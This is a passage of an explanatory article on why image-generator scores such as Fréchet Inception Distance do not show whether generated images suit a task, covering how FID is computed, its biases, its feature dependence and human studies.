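# Why Image Quality Scores Do Not Show Whether a Generated Image Suits Its Purpose

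## What it means for a generated image to suit its purpose

Fitness for purpose, also called task adequacy, is how well a specified user or system can do a specified task with a generated image or set of images. Evaluations of image generators mostly measure instead how closely the images resemble real photographs, how much people like them, or how faithfully they follow a written request. Researchers have debated since at least 2015 whether a high score on any of these measures means that an image will suit its purpose.

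### How a generator makes an image

A generator turns random numbers into images. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (Ranganath and Singhal, 2026) writes this as x = G(z), where z is a random draw from a simple distribution such as the bell curve, G is a transformation learned from data, and x should look like another draw from the process that produced the training images.

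*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes the usual design of a text-to-image generator. A text encoder converts the written prompt into lists of numbers, which guide a second network as it builds the image, typically in a compressed form rather than pixel by pixel. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in steps. Flow-matching models learn a straighter route from noise to image, which can save steps, while autoregressive models produce the image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. None of these designs has a separate mechanism for "exactly four objects" or for the wording of a sign, so the model has to meet such demands through a smooth mapping between words and pixels. Abdoli and colleagues give this as the reason why counting and lettering remain hard while colour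 and composition come more easily. This difference affects whether an image suits its purpose, because some jobs depend on colour and others on an exact count.

Many scores rely on another kind of network, which takes in an image and turns it into a long list of numbers, called its features. With these numbers as coordinates, each image becomes a point in a feature space, and the distance between two points is used to measure how different the images are. Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of this. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) shifted small photographs by a pixel or two, a hardly visible change, and found that the closest match by pixel distance could be a different picture. Distances in a feature space can be little affected by such shifts, but which images count as near depends on the task the network was trained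 to do.

### Five qualities that come apart

Suppose a road crew needs a picture showing where to put barriers at a junction. Someone prompts an image generator for a photograph of a cyclist waiting at the junction at dusk, with three orange barriers across the left lane. The resulting image could have any one of the following qualities and lack the rest.

**Sample realism** is how well a single generated image could pass for a real one. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) calls an image realistic if it is a plausible draw from a stated distribution, so a scanned handwritten digit is realistic as a handwritten digit but not as a natural photograph. A realistic image can still have the wrong content. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) notes that a decompression program could achieve perfect realism without receiving any information about the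 original image, by returning a random picture from a stock of realistic ones. The road crew might get a wholly believable image that looks like an accidental phone snapshot of a carpet, but is ugly, doesn't match the prompt and doesn't help with barriers.

**Distribution realism** is how closely a set of generated images matches the variety and proportions of real ones. A generator that always returns the same convincing picture passes any test that judges images one at a time, though, as Theis observes, a person rating a stream of its output would soon notice. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) measures distribution realism in a feature space with two quantities. Density reflects how many generated images fall in the neighbourhoods of real ones, and coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated neighbour. High density with low coverage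 means that the generated images sit close to real ones but crowd into a few regions. A set can also have realistic variety while every image in it looks false. Imagine a thousand junction scenes with the true mix of weather, hours and traffic, in which every wheel is melted and every kerb smeared. Few would show the three barriers, and none would be attractive or usable. An exact match between the two distributions would leave no single image looking false, but actual generators match only in part, and scores compare only some features.

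**Visual appeal** is how much people like looking at an image. *UniPercept* (2025), a paper on how models perceive images, distinguishes appeal ("Is this beautiful?") from technical quality ("Is this technically clean?"). A sharp, noise-free picture of a drainpipe is technically clean but may not appeal to anyone. The rating guide in *ImagenWorld* (2026), a benchmark of image generators, instead counts cleanness and ease of reading as part of appeal, so two published appeal scores may not measure the same thing. For the crew, an example of a visually appealing image would be a luminous painting of a mountain lake.

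**Prompt adherence** is how fully an image shows what its prompt describes. *ImagenWorld* rates it from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (fully aligned). A crude crayon drawing could score 5 if it showed the cyclist, the dusk and the three orange barriers across the left lane. The crew still couldn't tell from it how far apart to place the barriers, because the prompt didn't mention distances. People seldom put everything they need in a prompt, and adherence doesn't measure whether an image meets the needs they left out.

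A plain grey plan of the junction, seen from above, would be **fit for purpose** even though it shows no cyclist, no dusk and nothing orange. It marks the positions and distances, so the crew can work from it.

### Fitness belongs to the image and the task together

More exactly, fitness for purpose is the expected result when a named observer does a named task with the image or set. In symbols,

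F(S; o, t) = E[u(o(S, c))],

where S is the image or set, c is a case on which observer o does task t, o(S, c) is what the observer then does, u is the value of that outcome for the task, and E is the average over cases. For the crew, a case might be one evening's work and u the share of barriers in the right place. For a set of training images, the observer is the algorithm that learns from them, and u might be its accuracy on new photographs.

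The definition comes from medical imaging. According to *Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines*, the accepted framework there is to judge a system by how well a specified observer performs a specified task. *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography*, a study of a scanning technique that combines light and sound, uses "observer" to mean whatever performs the task, which need not be a person. Early studies typically use computer models in place of human readers.

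F has no value until someone specifies o and t. The grey plan that suits the crew is useless for teaching a program to recognise cyclists, and it is less useful to a new recruit who cannot read plans. An observer's opinion of an image also cannot replace the result of the task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a pilot study that simulated progressively lower radiation doses in head scans. Radiologists' ratings of the images declined smoothly with dose, but their performance at detecting strokes changed more like a step, and they did well with images they had declared unacceptable. The study was only a pilot, and Wolfe gives it a few lines, but it is a real example of images that suited a task even though the people doing it had rejected them.

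### Three ways of assessing images

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, by Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2026), sorts the assessment of medical images into three kinds. The scheme also applies to generated images, with one adjustment.

A task-based assessment has observers do the task and compares their answers with a reference standard, which may be a test object with a known number of lesions, another type of scan, or the consensus of an expert panel. The result is a measure such as sensitivity, the share of real lesions that the observers find. This is the only one of the three methods that measures fitness for purpose directly, but it takes the most work, because somebody must establish the right answers and organise several observers. The result may hold only for the scanner settings, software version and background information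 used in the test, and nobody can assume it extends to another task. Delfino and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every task for a device with many uses.

Subjective assessment takes less work because nobody has to define a task. Readers give each image an overall mark, often from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Because the marks aren't tied to a task, one study can cover many kinds of image, but the marks cannot show whether an image answers a particular diagnostic question. Readers also differ in what they mean by the same mark.

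Computed assessment needs no human readers. A formula such as root mean squared error, the typical pixel-by-pixel difference from a reference image, can score any number of images with little computation per image, but it uses no information about the task. An image generated from a prompt also has no original to serve as the reference, so computed scores for generators compare the image with its prompt, or a whole set of images with a reference set of real ones. The widely used Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) makes the second kind of comparison in a feature space.

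The three kinds can give conflicting results for the same image. Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a brain scan and reconstructed the scan from reduced data, once by a conventional method and once with a neural network. At a fourfold speed-up both reconstructions kept the lesion, and at eightfold both lost it. The conventional eightfold image was visibly poor, so a radiologist would have known to distrust it. The network's eightfold image looked good enough for diagnosis. It did better on both appearance and measured error than the conventional fourfold image, which still showed the lesion. This is a single constructed example, though they also cite a clinical study of liver lesions that found a similar conflict.

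### Why one score cannot serve every purpose

Task-based testing is expensive and narrow, so the temptation is to find one cheap score and use it everywhere. The case against doing so has four steps:

1. A score gives each generator one number, and so puts the generators in one order.
2. A purpose also puts them in an order, by the expected result F.
3. Some pairs of purposes put the same two generators in opposite orders.
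4. No single order can match two opposite ones, so no single score is right for both purposes.

In a hypothetical comparison, generator A makes polished images that follow the prompt closely and look much alike. Generator B makes plainer, more varied images that follow the prompt less closely.

| Purpose | Result counted | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood board | Images a designer keeps, out of 20 | 14 | 8 |
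| Training a pedestrian detector | Pedestrians the detector then finds in real footage, out of 100 | 58 | 71 |
| Wiring diagram | Diagrams from which an electrician wires the circuit correctly, out of 20 | 6 | 1 |

B is better for training the detector, but A is better for the designer and the electrician, so no single score can rank the two correctly for all three, and a tie would be wrong for each of them. Averaging the three rows does not help, because the average is also a single score, and computing it requires deciding how to weigh mood-board images against missed pedestrians.

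Published scores contain such exchange rates too. Abdoli and colleagues graded a picture meant to show a car-shaped mailbox against a list of weighted requirements worth 54 points. The shape was worth 10 points, and so was the correct address on the sign. The picture had the right address but the wrong shape, and it lost another 17 points for visible faults, which left it with 27 points, or 50%. A seller of novelty mailboxes could not use it, but someone who needed only a legible address on a snowy road might not care about the shape.

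The first two steps are close to definitions, although the second assumes that a purpose can be reduced to one value, and a client with several incompatible wishes may not have one. The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is a factual claim. Theis and colleagues showed by construction that it can be true. If a good model of photographs is diluted so that 99 draws in 100 are pure noise, it becomes a very poor source of pictures. Yet the probability it assigns to any real photograph falls at most a hundredfold, which is a loss of 4.61 on the logarithmic scale used for such models. Even for 32-by-32-pixel images, models can differ by thousands on that scale. The log probability a model assigns to new photographs also determines how compactly it can compress them, so the diluted model still compresses almost as well as the original. A generator that merely stores its training photographs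 and shows one at random produces convincing pictures but assigns poor probabilities to photographs it has not stored. The illustrator should therefore rank this generator above the diluted model, while the engineer building a compressor should rank it below.

Current generators can rank differently depending on what is scored. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 of them on five dimensions, using a judge model trained on the ratings of 80 art-school annotators. With Chinese prompts, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 beat its successor, Seedream 5.0, on quality by 54.4 to 52.6 but lost on creative generation by 60.6 to 65.3. These scores all come from one judge model and don't measure how well the images worked in use. Two other studies looked at use. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that generators with higher prompt-adherence scores tended to make worse training data when the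 prompts were only class names. In *ServImage*, Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared generators on paid design jobs and found that one led on total earnings and another on portraits.

Theis and colleagues concluded that a generative model can be properly assessed only in the context of an application. Five years later, *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) repeated as a maxim that "models should ultimately be evaluated according to the intended final task".

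The argument is narrower than that maxim. It rules out a single score for all purposes, but a score that is easy to compute may still track one purpose very well. In the invented table, any score that favours A works for both the mood board and the wiring diagram. One score can serve all the purposes that agree, and sometimes agreement may be wide. For example, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first on all five dimensions that Li and colleagues scored. Only measurement can show how often real purposes conflict. The argument also doesn't apply to reporting several scores side by side, though the reader then has to decide which of them matters for the job.

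A correct ranking of generators can still be of little use, because it doesn't show how good any of them is. Generator A is the better choice for wiring diagrams, but 14 of its 20 diagrams would mislead an electrician. Li and colleagues scored 18 generators for anatomical fidelity, and the best reached 20.9 out of 100. A publisher of anatomy textbooks could use that ranking to choose which generator to try first, but would still have to find out whether any of them produces images good enough to print.

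## How Fréchet Inception Distance is computed

A lower FID means a closer match to the reference set. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the score in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to assess generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe FID in *MIND* as the de facto standard for generators of every kind.

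### What the Inception Score lacked

FID replaced the Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. Both scores use Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, such as "bow tie" and "seat belt". For each generated image x, the network gives every category y a probability p(y|x). Averaging these over the whole set gives p(y). The Inception Score is then

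exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]),

where E is the average over images and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The score is high when the network is sure what each image shows and the set covers many categories. A generator that made one recognisable picture per category, and repeated those 1,000 pictures for ever, would get the maximum score of 1,000.

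The Inception Score is calculated without real images, a fault Heusel and colleagues set out to correct with FID. To compare the two scores, they damaged a set of celebrity photographs in six ways, including adding blur, noise and black rectangles, and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage in all six tests, whereas the Inception Score fluctuated or stayed flat, and in the worst case improved. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports that the Inception Score behaved more regularly in its own tests. The damage Heusel and colleagues used was also crude, with noise making up three quarters of each picture at the highest setting. FID can evidently detect gross faults, but the differences between good generators are much smaller.

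### From two sets of images to one number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect a reference set and a generated set. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set as the reference and generated 50,000 images.
2. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels and feed it to Inception-v3.
3. Stop just before the network chooses a category. At that point it holds 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. Averaging each grid gives 2,048 features per image.
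4. For each set, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features. Treat these as the description of a Gaussian, which is a bell curve extended to 2,048 dimensions.
5. Compute the distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated. μr is the list of 2,048 feature means for the real images, and μg is the same list for the generated ones. The first term, ‖μr − μg‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Σr and Σg are the covariance matrices, each with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Their diagonal entries are the variances of individual features, and the other entries measure how two features vary together. The matrix square root (ΣrΣg)^½ gives ΣrΣg when multiplied by itself. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two covariance matrices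 are equal, the square root equals Σr and the second term is zero.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the formula to a 1957 paper in which Maurice Fréchet asked how far apart two probability distributions are. One answer is to pair the points of one distribution with the points of the other so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. That minimum is the squared Fréchet distance, now better known as the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. It is usually hard to compute in many dimensions, but Dowson and Landau showed that for two Gaussians it reduces to the formula above. Heusel and colleagues kept only means and covariances "for practical reasons". They then chose the Gaussian because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond a given mean and covariance.

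### The formula with a single feature

With one feature instead of 2,048, the means are single numbers and each covariance matrix shrinks to a variance, σ². The second term becomes σr² + σg² − 2σrσg, so the whole formula is

FID = (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)².

Suppose the feature records how dark a street scene is, and the real photographs have mean 0 and spread (standard deviation) 1. Two imaginary generators compare with them as follows:

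| Generator | Mean | Spread | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5² + 0² = 0.25 |

Generator A gets the average brightness right but has half the variety, with few bright noons and few black nights. Generator B has the full variety, but all its scenes are too dark by the same amount. The two generators have the same Fréchet Inception Distance, even though their faults would matter differently to someone training a pedestrian detector and someone illustrating a leaflet.

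The two terms can also offset each other. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan built pairs of face sets that differed in the share of faces with one attribute, such as a hat. As the share approached 100% in one set and zero in the other, their means moved apart, which raised the first term. But each set also became more uniform, which lowered the second.

A generator can even score a perfect FID of 0 while getting the distribution wrong. Suppose half the real photographs show noon, with a darkness of −1, and half show midnight, with a darkness of +1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. If the darkness of a generator's images follows a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance, its FID is 0. Yet it most often produces dusk, at 0, which none of the real photographs show, and about 38% of its images lie within half a unit of dusk. Fréchet's original distance is above 0 in this case,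 because even the best pairing, which matches every generated value below 0 with −1 and every value above 0 with +1, has an average squared distance of 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40. Wu cites Gelbrich's general result from 1990 that the formula gives only a lower bound on the true squared distance when the distributions are not Gaussian.

Berthet and colleagues exploited this gap with real images. They computed 4,096 points in the feature space whose mean and covariance exactly match those of a reference set. They then adjusted the pixels of 4,096 copies of one picture, too slightly for anyone to see, so that each copy's features moved towards one of those points. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, although the copies would still have looked identical to a viewer. Nobody would produce such a set by accident, but it shows that images can have a low FID with little visible variety.

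### Errors of estimation

The formula uses the means and covariances of everything a generator could produce, but an evaluator can only estimate them from a sample. If a generator matches reality exactly on one feature with a standard deviation of 1, the average of that feature over N generated images will still fall slightly above or below the true mean. The formula squares this difference, so an error in either direction raises the score, by 1/N on average. Similar errors arise for all 2,048 means and for the 2.1 million distinct entries of the covariance matrix.

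Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured how sample size affects the FID of StyleGAN2, a GAN that they had trained on photographs of faces. The FID was 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Fresh samples of the same size changed these scores by only about 0.05, so chance doesn't explain the differences. In an experiment with 64-pixel images, Berthet and colleagues found that FID could reliably distinguish a generator's output from a second batch of real photographs only when they used more than 10,000 images.

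If every generator's score rose by the same amount, evaluators could fix the sample size and rank generators safely. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that this is not so. The expected score with N generated images is approximately

FID∞ + K/N,

where FID∞ is the score with unlimited images and K depends on the generator. Imagine that generator A has FID∞ = 10 and K = 20,000, while B has FID∞ = 10.5 and K = 10,000. With 10,000 images A scores 12.0 and B scores 11.5, so B appears better. With 50,000 images A scores 10.4 and B 10.7, and the order reverses. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two GANs of identical design that they had trained separately.

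*Demystifying MMD GANs* points out that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. Chong and Forsyth remove most of the bias by computing the score at several sample sizes N, plotting it against 1/N and extending the line to 1/N = 0. When they used 50,000 images to predict the score at 100,000, the predictions were accurate. They conclude that nobody should ever compare generators at a fixed sample size. That seems too strong, because the difference in bias at 50,000 images in the invented example is only 0.2, which could reverse a near-tie but not a gap of several points.

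Image processing can introduce larger errors in FID than sampling does. Software that shrinks a photograph should first blur it in proportion to the reduction, or fine detail turns into jagged false patterns. Some widely used programs do not do this. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank one set of real faces with different programs and computed FID between the results, which should have been close to 0. It was 0.64 between two methods that blur correctly, but more than 4.3 between a correct method and the one in a common FID program. That second difference was larger than the FID between StyleGAN2's faces and real ones, which was 2.98 with correct resizing throughout.

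File compression also changes FID. Real 256-pixel faces saved as JPEG files at quality 75, a common default, had an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, though the two sets looked the same. For a generator trained on JPEG photographs of churches, compressing the output improved FID from 4.00 to 3.48, because compression added traces that the generator had not fully learned to imitate. FID also depends on the version of Inception-v3. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got 5.30 for their face generator with the TensorFlow version and 3.69 with the PyTorch version.

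Using one program throughout removes mismatches between programs, but researchers must still choose which one to use. Parmar and colleagues found cases where the choice of resizing method changed which generator, or which stage of one generator's training, scored best.

### What the features record

Even a perfect estimate of FID only measures the distance between Inception features, which Inception-v3 learned in order to name objects. A network that names objects should give the same answer for a sharp image of a dog and a blurred one. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that FID must therefore miss much of what people notice about quality.

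They divide an image x into its content xₛ, meaning what it shows, and its appearance xₐ, such as texture and sharpness. They write φ(x) for the features and I(a; b) for mutual information, the amount that knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. Then

I(xₛ, xₐ; φ(x)) = I(xₛ; φ(x)) + I(xₐ; φ(x) | xₛ).

The first term on the right is what the features reveal about content. The second is what they reveal about appearance to someone who already knows the content. Training for recognition increases the first and, according to Jia and colleagues, reduces the second. They then let q stand for the quality of the image. Since the features depend on q only through the image, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

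I(q; x) ≥ I(q; φ(x)).

They conclude that any compression not designed to preserve quality "must lose information" about it.

The first equation holds for every network, so it cannot show that the appearance term is small in this one. The inequality allows its two sides to be equal, in which case the features lose no information about quality. This would happen if quality meant sharpness alone and one of the 2,048 features recorded sharpness exactly. The inequality also applies to the alternative that Jia and colleagues propose, which reduces a 256-by-256-pixel image to 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096, or 1,536 bits, compared with about 1.57 million in the raw image. They have a separate reason to expect these codes to preserve appearance, since the network that produces them learned to rebuild images from them, but only measurement can confirm that the codes do so.

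FID's features preserve some information about appearance, though apparently unevenly. Blur and noise raised FID in tests by Heusel and colleagues, and JPEG compression too slight to see raised it to 21. Jia and colleagues list texture among the things that recognition training suppresses, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape.

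Kabra and Balakrishnan tested this on faces. They made 1,427 pairs of synthetic faces, with each pair differing, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute. With Inception features, the Fréchet distance responded most to hats and very little to wrinkles, face shape or frowning. They also blurred parts of real faces, and blurring the eyes made almost no difference to the distance. Features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, responded to every change they tried. The attribute results are approximate because editing one attribute of a synthetic face can alter others, but the blurring test avoids this problem by using real photographs.

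Averaging each 8-by-8 grid discards where in the grid each value occurred, because the average is the same whichever cells hold the high values. Each cell already summarises a region of the image, so some information about arrangement remains.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues explain why hats affect FID so much. The network computes each of its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories as a weighted sum of the 2,048 features plus a constant. Those categories include several kinds of cat but no person or face. To find which parts of an image affected FID most, the researchers added single images to a set of 49,999 and traced the change in FID back to regions of the added image. In portraits, the influential regions were mostly outside the face, on things like seat belts and bow ties, while in pictures of cats they were more often on the cat.

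They then tried to lower FID without changing the generator. First they selected its images so that Inception-v3's top categories, such as "bow tie" or "seat belt", occurred as often as among the real photographs. This cut FID for faces from 5.30 to 4.70. Next they generated 250,000 candidates and adjusted the chance of picking each one to minimise FID directly, matching all the features at once. FID for faces fell to 1.78, and for pictures of places it fell by 72%, from 12.96 to 3.59. The selected images did not look clearly better. Measured with CLIP features instead of Inception-v3's, the distance for faces fell by only 4.3%. In a further test, matching just the few categories the network ranked highest for each image achieved most of the reduction in FID.

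Some of the improvement may be real, since the distance in CLIP features fell by 11% for places. But most of the gain came from matching ImageNet categories, many of them irrelevant to the subject. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for detecting failed training and for tracking one generator as it learns. They distrust it most for comparing generators that differ in design or training, as a buyer choosing between products has to do, because one generator may happen to reproduce the irrelevant categories better.

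### What never enters the calculation

A program calculates FID from only two lists of means and two covariance matrices, one of each for the real images and one of each for the generated images. These don't contain any information about the prompts, so the score would stay the same if someone shuffled the generated images and paired each one with the wrong prompt.

The calculation of Fréchet Inception Distance includes no information about the user, so a street plan contributes the same amount to the score whoever has to read it. The task can affect the score only through the choice of reference images. If an evaluator used real junction plans as the reference, photographs of cyclists would probably score badly, but the score still wouldn't depend on whether a crew could place barriers using the generated plans.

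FID also does not measure whether any single image is correct. Replacing one image in a set of 50,000 shifts the mean of each feature by one fifty-thousandth of the difference between the two images' values for that feature. A wiring diagram with two wires swapped would probably have almost the same features as the correct diagram, and the calculation includes no information about which diagram would work.

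## Where distribution scores disagree with visible quality

A lower FID might still mean more realistic images, even if FID carries no information about a task. Researchers have tested this by comparing scores with people's judgements and by training generators to improve their scores.

### The human study of 2023

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran what they describe as the largest human experiment on image generators up to that time. They tested 41 generators, each trained on CIFAR10 (small photographs), ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) or LSUN (bedrooms). More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers. In each trial, a participant saw one image, either generated or a training photograph, and judged whether it was real or fake. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, and a higher rate means more convincing images.

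No existing metric correlated strongly with the human error rate, which measures how often people failed to tell generated images from real ones. With Inception features, none of the common scores correlated strongly with it on any dataset except CIFAR10. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and about as often as GANs on the faces dataset, but GANs often had the better FID.

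FID also responds to variety, but greater variety does not seem to explain the GANs' better scores. Stein and colleagues measured variety on ImageNet with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. Within each category, most diffusion models came closer than GigaGAN to the variety of the real photographs, yet GigaGAN had a better FID. Participants also do not seem to have mistaken photographs for fakes because they were unusual, which would have penalised generators that produce unusual images. About 13 people judged each real photograph, and their errors were unrelated to how unusual it was.

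To test the remaining possible cause, the features, Stein and colleagues repeated the calculations with other networks and got much better agreement from DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels. Heat maps showed that in bedroom pictures the Inception features responded mostly to a single object, while DINOv2 features also responded to the layout of the room. Changing the formula made little difference, since the Fréchet distance and a kernel distance ranked the generators in almost the same order when they used the same features. Stein and colleagues therefore called on researchers to drop Inception-v3 from all image evaluation.

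The case for DINOv2 is good but partly circular, because researchers used the same human answers to help select it and to show that it agrees with people. The DINOv2 distance also depends more on realism than on variety. One diffusion model visibly lost variety under strong guidance, a setting that pushes images towards typical examples of their category, but still scored very well. Some researchers have since reported the DINOv2 distance alongside FID, as *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) does.

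### Generators that score better than photographs

ImageNet includes 50,000 validation photographs that are separate from its training photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 between the two sets. Several recent generators score below 1.5 against the same training photographs. By FID, their output is therefore closer to the training photographs than the real photographs in the validation set are.

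Yang and colleagues trained generators to lower FID directly. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, but one training step can handle only about a thousand. They therefore kept running averages of the features of recent images, computed FID from those averages, and adjusted the generator only through the newest batch. Their lowest FID was 0.72. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) got 0.85 when they compared 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet training set with the whole set. The two teams' software may differ slightly, but a generator should not be able to score better than a sample of the reference set itself.

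People could still tell generated images from real photographs. Yang and colleagues showed 17 voters pairs of image grids from the same category and asked which had the higher visual fidelity. The whole study collected 2,929 votes, and voters favored the validation photographs over even the strongest generator's images.

They propose a score that uses several feature spaces. For each feature space φ, they divide the generator's Fréchet distance by that of the validation photographs:

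FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as far from the training photographs as other photographs are, and 2 means twice as far. FDr⁶ is the average of this ratio over six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. These networks were trained in different ways. For example, MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs, while SigLIP2 and CLIP were trained on images paired with text.

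For one small generator, called pMF-B, the six ratios were 1.98, 1.93, 10.13, 13.81, 31.03 and 23.30, which average 13.70. With Inception features alone, the generator's distance seemed to be only about twice that of real photographs. The last two ratios, from the networks trained with text, make up two thirds of the total, so FDr⁶ depends heavily on which networks are included. Like FID, it relies on means and covariances. Yang and colleagues present it as a more robust automatic score, not as a substitute for human judgement. No generator they tested matched the photographs' FDr⁶ of 1. A model called BAR-L, with an FID of 1.01, had an FDr⁶ of 3.57, and their own best result was 1.89 for images of the same size. *FeaTok* (2026) already uses FDr⁶ for its main results and moves FID to an appendix.

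The same experiments also provide some evidence in FID's favour. Training pMF-B on FID alone lowered its FID from 3.31 to 0.81, and Yang and colleagues judged the images visibly better. The ratio fell in all six feature spaces, so the improvement was not confined to Inception features. The human votes can't confirm this improvement, because the generators in that study were trained on three feature spaces at once.

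FID was still a poor guide to which version of the generator was best. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on SigLIP2 features instead, its FID rose to 7.71, more than twice the starting value. But its FDr⁶ fell to 5.85, compared with 10.81 after training on FID, and the objects in its images had better structure.

Training a generator on FID does not always improve its images. JiT-H, which normally takes many steps to produce an image, was trained on FID to do so in one. Its FID improved from 1.97 to 0.72, but its FDr⁶ worsened from 7.66 to 10.18. Vashist and colleagues, using a different measure, also found the retrained JiT-H worse in both realism and variety. Cutting the number of steps may explain part of the decline, but FID did not reflect the decline at all. In a deliberate stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores, making each training step 100 times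 larger than usual. The resulting images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts. Their FID was 2.09, which was better than the original 3.31, while their FDr⁶ was 50.66.

### The choice of reference photographs

Researchers often reuse a reference set from earlier work without explaining why. Lee and Pak (2026) tested how much the choice of reference set matters in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*. They used one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and varied only the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. For each of six reference sets, they generated one image per reference image, then computed FID and the average ImageReward, a score from a network that predicts human preferences.

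ImageReward generally rose as the generator took more steps, but whether FID improved depended on the photographs used for comparison. FID improved on the two sets of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. It got worse on ImageNet and on two sets of everyday scenes, COCO and Flickr30K. The result on the sixth set, MJHQ-30K, was in between.

Lee and Pak describe each reference set with two numbers, density and effective rank. Density measures how tightly the images cluster in feature space. It is the average of −log d, where d is an image's distance to its 80th-nearest neighbour in the set. CelebA-HQ scores −2.36 and Flickr30K −2.80, which correspond to typical distances of about 10.6 and 16.4. Effective rank measures how many directions the features spread over. It is exp(H), where H is the entropy of each direction's share of the total spread. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank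 of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. Across the six sets, effective rank ranged from 1,220 for CelebA-HQ to 1,431 for ImageNet.

Differences in density explained 71% of the variation between reference sets in how FID changed with the number of steps, and differences in effective rank explained 66%. The effect persisted when Lee and Pak replaced the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance, and when they separately replaced Inception features with DINOv2 features. With DINOv2 features, density and effective rank explained even more of the variation, 83% and 84% respectively. Using better features, as Stein and colleagues proposed, therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the reference set.

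Six sets and one generator are limited evidence for a general law. The two face sets differ greatly from the others on both numbers and may produce most of the correlation. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO, yet FID worked better on it. ImageReward also only predicts what people would prefer. But the change in direction between faces and everyday scenes doesn't depend on either descriptor.

Lee and Pak recommend concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, but *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes FID as especially misleading on FFHQ because faces have little to do with ImageNet's categories. The two views are compatible if FID is safer for tracking one generator than for comparing different ones, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues hold. Either way, a set of faces is not a usable reference for assessing pictures of road junctions.

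### Separating poor images from poor variety

FID can worsen while individual images improve because it combines two faults, too little variety and unrealistic images, in one number. Suppose real photographs have a spread of 2 on some feature, and two generators have the correct mean but spreads of 1 and 3. By the one-feature formula, both have an FID of 1, although the first generator's images vary too little and some of the second's fall outside the range of the photographs. Vashist and colleagues attribute the problem to the score's symmetry. Swapping the real and generated sets doesn't change the score, so it measures the size of a difference but not its direction.

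Four other measures, including the density and coverage that Adamkiewicz and colleagues used, separate the faults using neighbourhoods. A point's neighbourhood is everything within the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set.

- **Precision** is the share of generated points that lie in at least one real point's neighbourhood.
- **Recall** is the share of real points that lie in at least one generated point's neighbourhood.
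- **Density** is the average number of real neighbourhoods that contain a generated point, divided by k. It has no connection with Lee and Pak's density, which describes a reference set on its own.
- **Coverage** is the share of real neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated point.

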